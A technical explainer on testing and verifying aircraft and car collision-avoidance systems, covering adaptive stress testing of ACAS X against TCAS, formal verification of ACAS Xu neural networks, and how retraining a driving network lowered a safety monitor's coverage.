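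A search program takes control of everything in the simulator that would normally be left to chance, such as how pilots manoeuvre before they receive an advisory. If $x_t$ is the random disturbance at time $t$, $s_t$ is the state of the simulator and $E$ is the set of failures, the program tries to solve

$$\max_{x_0,\dots,x_{T-1}} \; \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} p(x_t \mid s_t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad s_T \in E.$$

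Lee and colleagues do this with reinforcement learning. At each step the program receives a reward of $\log p(x_t \mid s_t)$, so less probable disturbances earn less reward. If the encounter ends in an NMAC, the program receives a bonus $R_E$. Otherwise it loses $d$, the distance between the aircraft at their closest, which guides the search toward closer encounters.

The FAA had supplied ACAS X as a compiled program with hidden internal state, so the search could not inspect or set that state. Lee and colleagues worked around this with random seeds. A seed is an integer that starts a simulator's random number generator, and the same seed always produces the same numbers. If the search chooses a seed for every second of the encounter, it can replay the encounter exactly by using the same sequence of seeds.

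The search builds a tree from these recipes. Each branch is a seed and each node is the sequence of seeds so far. On every pass, the program starts at the root and follows the branch with the highest value of

$$r_b + c\,\sqrt{(\ln n)/n_b},$$

where $r_b$ is the average reward that has followed from branch $b$, $n$ is the number of visits to the node, $n_b$ is the number of visits to the branch, and $c$ is a constant that sets how much the program explores. The second term favours branches that the program has rarely tried. A node also gains new branches as visits accumulate, about 25 after 100 visits with the published settings. When the program reaches a new node, it finishes the encounter with random seeds and uses the result to update the averages along the path. After a few thousand passes it returns the best encounter it has seen.

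In the first experiment, Lee and colleagues searched from 100 two-aircraft starting positions and found a near mid-air collision (NMAC) from 18 of them. Plain Monte Carlo, given the same computing time on the same laptop, found none at any of the time limits tested. Another 100 searches with three aircraft produced 25 NMACs. In several of those, each aircraft received conflicting messages from the other two, one ruling out a climb and the other ruling out a descent. An aircraft that receives both messages is supposed to stay level while the others go round it, but all three had received both, so they flew on towards each other. The ACAS X developers already knew of the problem, which also affected TCAS, and were working on it.

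Finding these NMACs does not show whether ACAS X caused them or failed to prevent them. For that, the search needs a second simulator.

### Searching two simulators at once

*Differential adaptive stress testing* runs the system under test in simulator 1 and a baseline system in simulator 2, and feeds both the same seeds. Written out for encounters that end in an NMAC or without one, the reward is

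$$R = R_E\,\mathbf{1}\{\text{NMAC}_1\} - d_1\,\mathbf{1}\{\text{no NMAC}_1\} - R_E\,\mathbf{1}\{\text{NMAC}_2\} + d_2\,\mathbf{1}\{\text{no NMAC}_2\} + \sum_t \left(\log \rho_{1,t} + \log \rho_{2,t}\right).$$

The first term pays the search for an NMAC in the tested system. If there isn't one, the second term subtracts the tested system's miss distance $d_1$, which pulls its aircraft together. The third term penalises an NMAC in the baseline. If the baseline has none, the fourth adds its miss distance $d_2$, which pushes the baseline's aircraft apart. The last term adds the log-likelihoods $\rho$ of the disturbances in both simulators, so the search prefers encounters that are plausible in each. Leaving out the likelihoods, a pair of runs can end in four ways:

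| Tested system | Baseline | Final reward |
|---|---|---|
| NMAC | No NMAC | $R_E + d_2$ |
| NMAC | NMAC | 0 |
| No NMAC | No NMAC | $d_2 - d_1$ |
| No NMAC | NMAC | $-R_E - d_1$ |

If the baseline is "no collision avoidance", a paired run has four possible outcomes: induced harm, unresolved harm, no harm, and harm prevented. The search would then target induced harm directly, which makes it a natural tool for finding inversions. Lee and colleagues instead used TCAS as their baseline, because they wanted to know what might get worse when airlines switched from it. Turning the mechanism off in simulator 2 would extend their comparison without requiring a change to the search algorithm.

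The choice of baseline affects which encounters the search can find. If two aircraft would collide with no system on board, and TCAS would separate them but ACAS X would not, a comparison with TCAS counts this as a failure of ACAS X, although ACAS X did not induce the collision. If TCAS and ACAS X would both steer two safely separated aircraft into a collision, the same comparison would not flag the encounter, because both systems fail.

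Two runs that share a seed are identical only until the systems first give different advice. After that, the aircraft are in different states, and the same seed can produce different disturbances in each run. Some of the difference in outcome may come from chance differences in what the pilots did next. Holland and colleagues avoided this in their large simulations by giving both systems identical encounter trajectories. An engineer who finds a suspicious encounter using shared seeds should replay it with identical trajectories before blaming the software.

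The fourth term has a smaller problem. In the single-simulator search, every NMAC earns the same bonus, so after finding one, the program can improve its score only by making the encounter more likely. In the two-simulator search, it can also improve its score by increasing the baseline's miss distance. The program may therefore return a less likely encounter because the baseline's miss distance is larger, and the balance between the two depends on the units the engineer uses for distance.

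### ACAS X against TCAS, and the reverse

Lee and colleagues ran 2,700 searches, each from a different starting encounter drawn from a model of American airspace, with 3,000 passes per search. They kept the ten best paths from each search, 27,000 in all. In 28 of these paths, a near mid-air collision (NMAC) occurred with ACAS X but not with TCAS. All 28 came from 10 starting encounters.

In the clearest example, two aircraft are closing vertically, each at more than 70 feet per second, nearly three times the rate of a standard climb advisory. One of them has also just turned towards the other. ACAS X advises both crews to level off, but in the five seconds before they respond, the altitude gap shrinks by more than 700 feet and the aircraft pass through each other's altitude. ACAS X then strengthens its advice in the same direction, which would have kept the aircraft apart before they crossed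 but now brings them back together. They have a near mid-air collision (NMAC) 40 seconds into the encounter. In the other simulator, TCAS never issues an advisory and the aircraft miss each other.

TCAS issued no alert, so its run also shows roughly what would have happened without collision avoidance. ACAS X therefore appears to have induced this NMAC, although the caveat about shared seeds still applies. Lee and colleagues connect the case to ACAS X's tendency to alert late, which avoids many unnecessary alerts but leaves less time when aircraft are climbing or descending fast. An earlier alert, no alert, or a reversal after the aircraft crossed might have helped.

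Late alerting fits some of the other examples better. In one, an aircraft turns while climbing at more than 80 feet per second towards another that is flying level. TCAS resolves the encounter by alerting both crews earlier. It is unclear from the published description whether the aircraft would have collided without any system on board, so the NMAC could be either induced or unresolved.

Another 2,700 searches with the roles reversed found 39 NMACs that occurred with TCAS but not ACAS X, from 22 starting encounters. Several had a similar mechanism. In one, two aircraft approach almost head-on at the same altitude, and TCAS issues its advisories just as they cross in altitude. Following the advisories brings them closer, so TCAS reverses them, but the aircraft cross again before the pilots respond. Following the reversal makes them cross a third time, and they have an NMAC. ACAS X alerts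 slightly earlier and keeps its original advisories. Lee and colleagues suspect that better tracking helped ACAS X, since both systems have to estimate the other aircraft's vertical speed from altitudes reported in 25-foot steps.

They were reassured that the search found 39 percent more NMACs for TCAS, in line with other studies, but the comparison is weaker than it looks. Ten paths from one starting encounter are often variations on the same failure, so it is better to count starting encounters, which gives 10 against 22. If the search were equally likely to succeed in both directions, a split at least that uneven would still occur about one time in twenty. The search's success rate also measures how easily the program finds failures rather than how often they happen.

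### The large-sample rates

For how often NMACs happen, the Monte Carlo results are much better evidence. Lee and colleagues reproduce Lincoln Laboratory figures for the same version of ACAS X that they used in the comparison:

| Encounter set | Encounters | NMACs per million, TCAS | NMACs per million, ACAS X | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model of American airspace | 5,956,128 | 218 | 174 | 20% |
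| SAVAL, a larger set | 75,173,906 | 436 | 363 | 17% |
| SA01, named after the late-reversal weakness | 100,000 | 41,060 | 18,730 | 54% |

ACAS X is safer than TCAS in all three sets. The search found some encounters that TCAS would have handled safely but that end in an NMAC with ACAS X. Neither the search nor the totals show how many of ACAS X's 174 NMACs per million in the first row come from such encounters.

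Holland and colleagues compared an earlier version of ACAS X with no system, which separates induced from unresolved harm. For every 1,000 NMACs that would occur without a system, TCAS induced about 16 and ACAS X about 8, both within the international limit of 20. The total risk ratio was 3.60 percent for TCAS and 1.48 percent for ACAS X, a 59 percent reduction. (The published table gives TCAS an unresolved rate of 1.90 percent, but the total and the stated improvement both imply 1.98.) The later version achieved a reduction of only 17 to 20 percent in the general encounter sets, so the size of the benefit depends on the version and the test.

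ACAS X halved the number of induced NMACs but reduced unresolved ones even more, so the induced share of all NMACs rose from 45 percent with TCAS to about 55 percent with ACAS X. A search with the mechanism switched off in the second simulator would therefore have targeted induced NMACs, the larger part of ACAS X's remaining risk.

### Reading the results of a search

Lee and colleagues report a probability density for each encounter, such as $1.7 \times 10^{-19}$ for the one in which ACAS X strengthened its advice after the crossing. They call this an unnormalised measure of likelihood. It is not the probability of the encounter happening, and its size depends on the units. If a model draws a vertical speed every second for 40 seconds, measuring it in feet per minute instead of feet per second divides the density by $60^{40}$, or about $10^{71}$, without changing how often the encounter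 occurs.

Densities can still rank paths of the same length in the same model, but a single path's density is weak evidence of the probability of a whole regime. Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020) point out in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* that the likelihood of the most likely failure is an upper bound on the likelihood of every other failure. That bound applies to each path separately. A million paths that are each half as likely as the most likely one have a combined probability 500,000 times as high as that path's, and the method does not count them. Koren and colleagues also warn that the search can settle on a local optimum, in which case even the bound on single paths fails.

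Lee and colleagues judged all 28 of the ACAS X encounters to be operationally rare. They are probably right, given how violently some of the aircraft manoeuvre, but the judgement comes from experts inspecting the encounters. To estimate how rare they are, an engineer would describe the regime in general terms, such as two aircraft closing vertically at more than 70 feet per second each and crossing before the pilots can respond. Importance sampling could then estimate how often that regime occurs and whether ACAS X raises the risk throughout it or only along one path.

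The 2,690 starting encounters that produced no ACAS X failure don't prove that the system is safe. Lee and colleagues say that when the search finds no NMAC, none may exist or the program may have missed one. Each search also keeps its starting position fixed, so it can't show whether moving one aircraft half a mile would have led to a failure. Some starting positions may also be unrealistic. In one published case, nobody could explain how the aircraft would have reached them.

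The simulation also assumed noiseless sensors and pilots who always obeyed, five seconds after a first advisory and three seconds after a later one. This makes the failures more convincing, because disobedient pilots can't have caused them. But it also excludes many situations in which collision warnings are known to do harm, such as the slow and contrary responses in the Boston monitoring data. The search could not have found the Überlingen collision, which required a crew to fly against their advisory. ACAS X's largest advantage in the large-sample figures is in the SA01 encounters, but the search also could not reveal any new weakness it has with a non-compliant pilot.

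Noiseless sensors may have hidden part of ACAS X's advantage, since it averages its costs over the possible states of the aircraft, while TCAS uses a single best estimate. In every simulated encounter, all the aircraft carried the same system. Katz and colleagues expect TCAS to stay in service long after ACAS X arrives, which means that many real encounters will involve both systems.

The method doesn't require any of these restrictions. Koren and colleagues applied it to a simulated self-driving car approaching a crosswalk, and let the search control both the pedestrian's movements and the car's sensor errors. An engineer could let the search choose pilots' response times in the same way, but would need to give each response a realistic probability. Otherwise the search will find collisions caused by pilots doing the opposite of what they are told, however unlikely that is.

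### Later uses

Katz and colleagues report that engineers have since applied adaptive stress testing to flight management systems, self-driving cars and large language models. A recent version for ships addresses one of the original method's main drawbacks, the need for a new search for every starting encounter. In *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to steer several other ships towards a vessel with a collision-avoidance system. The network has a memory of earlier observations because it receives only partial information from the simulator, and its reward discourages abrupt course changes that no real ship would make.

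Sitorus and colleagues report that the trained attacker works across different encounters and improves with further training. It can also be made effective against another version of the collision-avoidance system, which would be useful to a company that updates its software often. The method is not a differential search, because the reward does not require a second system to stay safe. An attacker trained on the old version will be best at exploiting that version's weaknesses, so a new version may look safer than it is until the attacker has been trained enough on it.

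*Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) applies the two-system comparison to software updates. Differential testing here means running successive versions of an autonomous system on the same automatically generated inputs and flagging any difference in behaviour, whether for better or worse. This suits learned controllers because their developers keep revising the training data and control policies, and a retrained controller can improve on average but get worse in some conditions where the previous one was safe. If the safety mechanism increases risk in both versions under the same conditions, comparing them will not reveal the problem, so the engineer still needs a run with the mechanism off.

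## Proving or refuting the safety of a neural collision avoidance system

A search that finds no failure may have missed one. If a neural network is small enough, a program can instead analyze every input in a region at once. Researchers have often tried this on prototype networks for ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for unmanned aircraft. One attempt to prove the networks safe instead revealed an encounter in which they steer an aircraft off a safe path and into a near mid-air collision (NMAC).

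### Compressing a table into networks

Every second, the prototype picks one of five advisories: "clear of conflict", meaning no manoeuvre is needed, or a weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second) turn to the left or right. Its seven inputs are the distance, bearing and relative heading of the other aircraft (the *intruder*), both aircraft's speeds, the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation, and the previous advisory.

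Like the airliner version, ACAS Xu began as a table of expected costs, which engineers calculated from a model and costs that people had specified. Each extra input multiplies the size of such a table, and this one took up 2 gigabytes, a lot for certified aircraft computers. Engineers therefore trained neural networks to imitate it. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes 45 small networks that need less than 3 megabytes in total, one for each combination of the previous advisory and one of nine values of the vertical time.

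Compression can change the advice wherever two advisories have nearly the same cost. Suppose the network's estimate of every cost is within $\varepsilon$ of the table's. If $a_1$ is the cheapest advisory in state $s$ and $a_2$ the second cheapest, the network can disagree with the table only where

$$Q(s,a_2) - Q(s,a_1) \le 2\varepsilon.$$

These states lie along the boundaries between advisories, where the table's costs for the two choices are nearly equal. A wrong choice there adds little cost if every later choice is the best one, as the table assumes. But a network that keeps switching between left and right violates that assumption, and may send the aircraft more or less straight ahead.

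*Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) describes two open imitations of ACAS X, built because some of the real systems were not public. VerticalCAS advises climbs and descents, and HorizontalCAS advises turns. Each uses neural networks trained to approximate a table of advisory scores. In training, an error that could change the advice counted at least 40 times as much as one that could not. Even so, the VerticalCAS networks gave the same advisory as the table only 94.9 percent of the time, and the HorizontalCAS networks 97.9 percent. Some of the differences may be improvements, because a network varies smoothly between the table's grid points, but the percentages don't show which differences are dangerous.

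### Checking a single advisory

To verify a network, an engineer specifies a region of inputs and a required output, and a solver searches the region for a counterexample, an input that violates the requirement. If the solver proves that none exists, the requirement holds for every input in the region.

Property 3 of the ten that Katz, Barrett and colleagues tested says that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. The exact region is:

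- a distance of 1,500 to 1,800 feet;
- a bearing within 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees) of straight ahead;
- a relative heading of at least 3.10 radians, where $\pi$ would be exactly head-on;
- speeds of at least 980 feet per second for the aircraft and 960 for the intruder.

Each hidden node in these networks adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive, or zero otherwise. Knowing which totals are positive would reduce the whole network to linear equations, which are easy to solve. But each network has 300 hidden nodes, so there are $2^{300}$ possible combinations of positive and zero cases. Reluplex, the solver that the paper introduces, first lets nodes break the positive-or-zero rule and then repairs them one at a time. It splits a node into separate positive and zero cases only after repairing it five times. Splitting about a tenth of the nodes often made it unnecessary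 to split the rest. The problem is NP-complete, however, so no known method is fast on every network.

| Property | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: "clear of conflict" costs less than a fixed limit | Held in 41 networks, timed out in 4 | 110 |
| 2. Same conditions: "clear of conflict" is never the worst choice | Held in 1, failed in 35 | 23 |
| 3. Intruder ahead and approaching: not "clear of conflict" | Held in all 42 tested | 8 |
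| 4. Slower intruder ahead, moving away: not "clear of conflict" | Held in all 42 tested | 3 |
| 5. Near intruder from the left: "strong right" | Held in 1 | 5 |
| 6. Intruder far enough away: "clear of conflict" | Held in 1 | 50 |
| 7. Large vertical separation: no strong turn | Timed out | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | Failed in 1 | 11 |
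| 9. Nearby intruder after "weak right": "strong left" | Held in 1 | 28 |
| 10. Distant intruder: "clear of conflict" | Held in 1 | 6 |

The researchers judged the failures of property 2 acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory. The counterexample to property 8 was a real disagreement between the network and the table. Simulations had already shown signs of it, and the engineers planned to retrain the network.

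Property 3 held everywhere, but that can be weak evidence of safety because the property covers only aircraft that are less than a second apart and approaching each other at more than 1,900 feet per second. In that time, a strong turn moves an aircraft sideways by little more than 20 feet, so two aircraft at the same altitude will have an NMAC whatever the network advises. The property is still a useful sanity check, but safety depends on the advice the network gave half a minute earlier.

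Verification tools have improved since 2017. By 2019 Julian and Kochenderfer could answer 14.8 billion queries in 227 CPU-hours with Reluval, although each query covered a tiny region and their networks were less than half the size. Slides by Genin, Papusha and colleagues, *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight*, report about 50 verified safety properties of the ACAS Xu networks and describe the networks as a standard benchmark for such tools. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) adapts the Reluplex approach to convolutional networks, which are used to recognise images. Size remains a problem because an image network can have millions of parameters. Genin and colleagues also list an obstacle that faster tools don't remove, the cumulative effect of many decisions.

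### Following every possible encounter forward

*Closed-loop* verification covers the aircraft as well as the network. Each advisory changes the aircraft's position, which changes the network's next input, and the verification checks whether any such sequence ends in a near mid-air collision (NMAC).

Julian and Kochenderfer divide the possible encounters into small cells, 653,600 for VerticalCAS. For each cell, Reluval finds every advisory that the network might give somewhere inside it. The program then marks every cell the aircraft could be in one second later under any of those advisories, and repeats from there. It stops when it reaches an NMAC or when the set of reachable cells no longer changes.

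The method assumes that any advisory possible in part of a cell is possible throughout the cell, so the computed reachable set includes every state the system can reach in the model and may include some it can't. If the set contains no NMAC, the system is safe in the model. An NMAC in the set may be real or may come from the approximation.

VerticalCAS passed, with at least 390 feet of vertical separation when the aircraft came together horizontally. It still passed when pilots accelerated up to 5 feet per second squared more or less than the standard amount (about 12 for a first climb or descent). Computing the possible advisories took 5.5 CPU-hours. HorizontalCAS also passed, keeping the two aircraft at least 1,046 feet apart horizontally, but only when its own aircraft flew at a fixed 200 feet per second and the intruder flew in a straight line at a fixed 185. Allowing slightly more variation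 in the turns made a near midair collision (NMAC) reachable. Networks trained to alert more readily could tolerate turn-rate variations of 0.2 degrees per second.

The proofs failed under more realistic conditions. With a pilot delay of up to three seconds, VerticalCAS could reach many NMACs. If an intruder is just above, the network advises a descent. A pilot who is still following an earlier advisory climbs instead and passes above the intruder, so the network reverses its advice, and this can happen again. Forbidding a second reversal restored the proof, much as the limit of one reversal had helped TCAS. For HorizontalCAS, position errors of 5 percent made the computation about a hundred times slower, and the proof failed because many cells could produce both "strong left" and "strong right". The method also could not prove safety when the intruder was as fast as the aircraft, partly because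 the approximation let the intruder get closer than it really could.

### Working backwards from the collision

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, worked backward from all possible near mid-air collisions to find how the aircraft could have reached them.

They first rounded the network's inputs, initially to 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees. A network with rounded inputs has only finitely many inputs, so the program can run it on the ones it needs instead of analyzing its nodes. The program divides the possible NMACs into 1,267,200 sets. For each set and each advisory, it calculates exactly where the aircraft must have been a second earlier, discards the positions where the network would have given a different advisory, and repeats the process from those that remain. If this reaches positions beyond 60,760 feet (10 nautical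 miles), where the network first becomes active, the rounded system can fail.

The program then replays that encounter with the original network. If the original avoids the NMAC, the program makes the rounding finer and tries again. Bak and Tran prove that this process eventually produces either a proof that the rounded system is safe or a real failure of the original.

The analysis assumes that the intruder flies straight at constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the aircraft follows each advisory immediately and exactly. Even under these favorable conditions, the program usually found a failure of the original network in less than a minute on a server with 128 virtual processors.

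The published traces give the starting positions and speeds, which is enough to calculate what would have happened if the aircraft had ignored ACAS Xu and flown straight on:

| Encounter | Aircraft speed (ft/s) | Intruder speed (ft/s) | Closest horizontal distance, straight flight (ft) | Horizontal distance in the NMAC (ft) | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn comes too late | 140 | 1,113 | 490 | 309 | Unresolved |
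| Intruder from behind | 114 | 1,100 | 4,260 | 254 | Induced |
| Fast aircraft | 964 | 1,198 | 4,740 | 499 | Induced |
| Slow intruder | 111 | 390 | 75 | under 500 | Unresolved |

In the second encounter, a slow aircraft has already cleared the path of a very fast one coming from behind. When the intruder is still about 9 nautical miles away, the network begins a right turn that lasts 54 seconds and covers nearly 90 degrees, bringing the slow aircraft back into the intruder's path. Bak and Tran point out that a system can do this and still look effective when evaluators compare total NMACs with and without it.

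The third encounter is an NMAC by less than two feet, but the network contributes a lot to it. The aircraft start at different altitudes, and on straight paths they would be more than 50,000 feet apart horizontally by the time they lost vertical separation. The network's right turn keeps the aircraft near the intruder until that moment. The first encounter is borderline for a different reason, because straight flight would have stayed outside the 500-foot threshold by only 10 feet.

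These single cases of induced harm don't establish an inversion. Nearby starting positions will usually lead to the same advisories and a similar ending, so the second encounter probably belongs to a small dangerous region. Intruders never turn in the model, so advising a turn when the aircraft is already on a safe course can only do harm. Real intruders sometimes turn, and an early manoeuvre may then help. To decide whether $D(c)$ is positive, an engineer would have to simulate slow aircraft with fast intruders behind them, using realistic intruder movements, with ACAS Xu on and off.

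Random simulation can find some of these failures, but much less efficiently. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters, sampling the operating range evenly. At equal altitudes, each batch contained about 17 NMACs. When the altitudes differed at the start, there were only about 7 in all 150 million runs. The fastest aircraft in any simulated NMAC was flying at 452 feet per second, while the backward analysis found an NMAC with an aircraft flying at 964.

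The same method can produce proofs for narrower conditions. It took about 32 minutes to prove the rounded system safe when the aircraft flew at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, though few unmanned aircraft fly that fast. At 950 to 1,000 feet per second, the attempted proof failed and led to the third encounter. With HorizontalCAS's fixed speeds of 200 and 185, the rounded ACAS Xu networks passed in 61 seconds.

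### Regions where an advisory is provably safe

A network can also be unsafe because it accurately copies an unsafe table. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues checked the advice of the airliner version of ACAS X without relying on the costs in its table. Their model was a *hybrid system*, which combines continuous motion with discrete decisions. For each advisory, they derived the positions and speeds from which an aircraft can safely follow it.

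*Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) restates their theorem. Suppose the aircraft start in the safe region for their current advisory, and the system issues a new advisory only if the aircraft are in the safe region for that one. Then the aircraft never collide, however many times the cycle of advising, accelerating and moving repeats. A formula defines the safe region by requiring the predicted positions to stay far enough apart at every moment.

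A simplified example shows how to use such a region. An aircraft is flying level, and an intruder flying level above it will pass in $T$ seconds. If the pilot immediately accelerates at 0.25 g to a climb of 25 feet per second, the aircraft gains about $25T - 39$ feet by the time they pass, provided $T$ is more than about three seconds. A descent at the same acceleration and speed loses the same amount. An advisory is safe in this example if the aircraft pass more than 100 feet apart vertically.

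| | No advisory | Climb | Descend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder 200 ft above, $T = 10$ | 200 ft, safe | 11 ft, NMAC | 411 ft, safe |
| Intruder 50 ft above, $T = 7$ | 50 ft, NMAC | 86 ft, NMAC | 186 ft, safe |

Jeannin and colleagues compared their safe regions with the advice from a real version of ACAS X and found that the two sometimes conflicted. *Formal verification of ACAS X, an industrial airborne collision avoidance system* extends the comparison to a newer version. Sometimes the aircraft are already too close for any advisory to work, so a conflict is most informative when another advisory would have been safe.

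In both rows of the example, a system that issues "climb" has chosen an unsafe advisory when a safe one existed. It induces harm only in the first row, where the aircraft would have passed safely without an advisory. In the second row, the harm is unresolved. Comparing advisories finds both kinds of bad advice, so an engineer still has to add the "no advisory" column to pick out the cases that matter for inversion. In this kind of model, that takes only one more calculation of the same sort.

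### Assumptions behind the proofs

A proof covers every state in its model, including states that no simulation would sample, but nothing outside the model. The models here leave out a lot. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer object in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* that earlier analyses of TCAS and ACAS X severely restricted the intruder's manoeuvres. *Safe Vertical Maneuvers for Non-deterministic, Accelerating Dynamics* (2017), by the independent verification team for ACAS X, extends the proofs to less predictable, accelerating motion.

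Some restrictions are hard to avoid. The table's designers accepted a small risk from violent but unlikely manoeuvres in exchange for fewer alerts. A proof doesn't account for how likely a manoeuvre is, so Julian and Kochenderfer had to assume gentler flying than the table's own model allows. Under wider assumptions, a proof may therefore fail because of a risk the designers chose to accept.

Other gaps are more technical. The successful proofs by Bak and Tran apply to the network with rounded inputs, so they would apply to a real aircraft only if its software rounded inputs the same way. The program also checks for NMACs only once a second, and two aircraft meeting head-on at 1,200 feet per second each could cross the whole 1,000-foot danger zone between checks. Standard methods can close this gap by enlarging the sets slightly, but that makes safety harder to prove.

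Pilot behaviour is harder to add because some pilots move in the opposite direction to their advisory, as the Boston monitoring showed. If a model allowed this at any moment, an NMAC would probably be reachable from almost any state, and no useful proof would be possible. Engineers can instead prove safety for pilots who respond within stated limits and use simulation to estimate the risk from those who don't.

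## A safety monitor that protects less as the driver it watches improves

Each proof in the previous section applies to one network with fixed weights. Developers of automated cars retrain their networks often and would have to redo such a proof every time. Many instead add a separate *safety monitor*, a simpler program that looks for imminent collisions and brakes. Retraining doesn't change the monitor, but testing it with one version of the network isn't enough to rely on it with later versions. In a 2022 experiment, further training made a simulated driver safer on its own but made the car crash more often when the driver was paired with its monitor.

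### The case for testing the monitor separately

Suppose a driving network would crash $r$ times per kilometre without a monitor, and the monitor prevents a share $k$ of those crashes, called its coverage. The car's crash rate with the monitor is then $r(1-k)$. If the network would crash once every 10,000 km and the monitor prevents 99 percent of those crashes, the car crashes once every million kilometres. Demonstrating that rate directly, with 95 percent confidence, would take about three million kilometres of driving without a crash. Estimating $r$ and $k$ separately takes far less driving.

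Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, call this shortcut "illusory". It works after retraining only if $k$ stays the same, and $k$ depends on the kinds of dangerous situation the driver gets into.

### The driver, the monitor and the paired runs

The driver in their experiment was a single neural network that handled everything from perception to motion control. They trained it by reinforcement learning in CARLA, an open-source simulator of city driving, and saved it at five points during training to get controllers C1 to C5. The hand-written monitor used a LiDAR (a laser scanner), which the network did not use. It compared successive scans to estimate how fast the car was closing on an object ahead, and braked if the car was too close to stop safely.

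Terrosi and colleagues combined 150 routes with four levels of traffic and four random seeds to make 2,400 scenarios. The lightest traffic had 30 pedestrians and 15 vehicles, and the other levels doubled the pedestrians, the vehicles or both. Each controller first drove every scenario without the monitor until it crashed or reached its destination. The simulator then replayed the recorded actions with the monitor on.

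The monitor could raise alerts throughout the replay, but it could brake only in the last two seconds before the recorded crash. Without this restriction, an early false alarm might have slowed the car so that it never met the hazard, and the replay would not have shown whether the monitor could handle that hazard. The restriction also prevented the monitor from causing a crash.

### A safer driver in a less safe car

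C2 and C5 were the two safest controllers without the monitor. The table gives their crashes per kilometre.

| Traffic | C2 alone | C5 alone | Coverage with C2 | Coverage with C5 | C2 and monitor | C5 and monitor | Change with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightest | 0.50 | 0.29 | 76% | 57% | 0.1200 | 0.1247 | +4% |
| Pedestrians doubled | 0.48 | 0.32 | 73% | 54% | 0.1296 | 0.1472 | +14% |
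| Vehicles doubled | 0.69 | 0.51 | 75% | 60% | 0.1725 | 0.2040 | +18% |
| Both doubled | 0.74 | 0.55 | 74% | 60% | 0.1924 | 0.2200 | +14% |

With doubled vehicles, C5 alone crashed 26 percent less often than C2 alone, but the monitor prevented only 60 percent of C5's crashes, compared with 75 percent of C2's. Multiplying each crash rate by the share of crashes the monitor missed gives 0.69 × 0.25 = 0.1725 for C2 and 0.51 × 0.40 = 0.204 for C5. With the monitor, C5 therefore crashed 18 percent more often than C2.

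In general, retraining makes the whole car less safe when $r_{\text{new}}(1-k_{\text{new}})$ is greater than $r_{\text{old}}(1-k_{\text{old}})$, which is the same as

$$\frac{1-k_{\text{new}}}{1-k_{\text{old}}} > \frac{r_{\text{old}}}{r_{\text{new}}}.$$

The left side is the factor by which the monitor's misses grow as a share of the driver's crashes, and the right side is the factor by which the driver improves. With doubled vehicles, the left side is 0.40/0.25 = 1.6 and the right side is 0.69/0.51 = 1.35. The car would have been as safe as before only if coverage had stayed above about 66 percent.

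A drop in coverage affects good monitors more than poor ones. Suppose retraining halves the driver's crash rate while coverage slips from 99 to 97.5 percent, a drop few people would worry about. The share of crashes the monitor misses rises from 1 to 2.5 percent, so the car crashes 25 percent more often even though the driver has improved.

An engineer who measured coverage with C2 and assumed it was the same for C5 would have underestimated the car's crash rate by 39 percent, averaged over the four traffic levels. Comparing C5 only with C4, the checkpoint before it, would also have missed the problem. The car was safer with C5 than with C4 at every traffic level, with and without the monitor, so the comparison would have shown an improvement even though the car had been safer with C2.

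### Which crashes the training removed

The natural explanation is that training removed errors the monitor could catch and left those it could not. That accounts for the fall in coverage, but it cannot by itself make the car less safe. The doubled-vehicle results can be split into the two kinds of crash:

| Crashes per km | C2 | C5 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor could prevent | 0.5175 | 0.306 | −41% |
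| Monitor could not prevent | 0.1725 | 0.204 | +18% |

If training had removed only preventable crashes, coverage would have fallen to 64 percent and the car's crash rate would have stayed at 0.1725. The car became less safe because C5 also had more crashes that the monitor could not prevent. Terrosi and colleagues illustrate this possibility with a diagram in which training removes hazards that the monitor could handle and adds some that it could not. They don't sort the crashes by type, so the cause of the additional ones is unknown. One possibility is that the driver learned to go faster, which would leave the monitor less room to brake.

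They also ask whether using the monitor's alerts in training would reduce coverage further. Developers have good reason to try it, and Phan et al. (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, retrained a network so that it rarely triggered the switch to its backup controller. This training targets the errors that the monitor detects, so we should expect coverage to fall. The fall is harmful only if undetected errors also increase, so both coverage and undetected errors need to be measured.

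### Coverage belongs to a driver and monitor together

The theory behind the experiment comes from research on conventional software. Popov and Strigini (2010), in *Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software*, analysed programs that check the output of other programs. A checker either detects a particular error or misses it. Its coverage is the share of the main program's errors that it detects, so coverage can't be calculated without specifying the main program. Changing that program could in principle move the coverage anywhere between 0 and 100 percent.

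Their analysis also exposes a mistake that is easy to make when testing by situation. Let $\theta(x)$ be the probability that the driver fails in situation $x$, and $C(x)$ the monitor's coverage of those failures. Averaging over the situations that the car meets,

$$P(\text{crash}) = E[\theta]\,(1 - E[C]) - \operatorname{Cov}(\theta, C).$$

The covariance is positive if the monitor works best where the driver fails most, and negative if it works worst there. Suppose a car meets two situations equally often. The driver fails 20 percent of the time in one and 1 percent in the other, and the monitor catches 90 percent of failures in one situation and 10 percent in the other. Multiplying the average failure rate by the average share of failures the monitor misses gives a crash probability of 5.25 percent. The true probability is 1.45 percent if the monitor's coverage is higher where the driver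 fails more often, and 9.05 percent if it is lower there. Retraining the driver can move a car from the first case towards the second without any change to the monitor.

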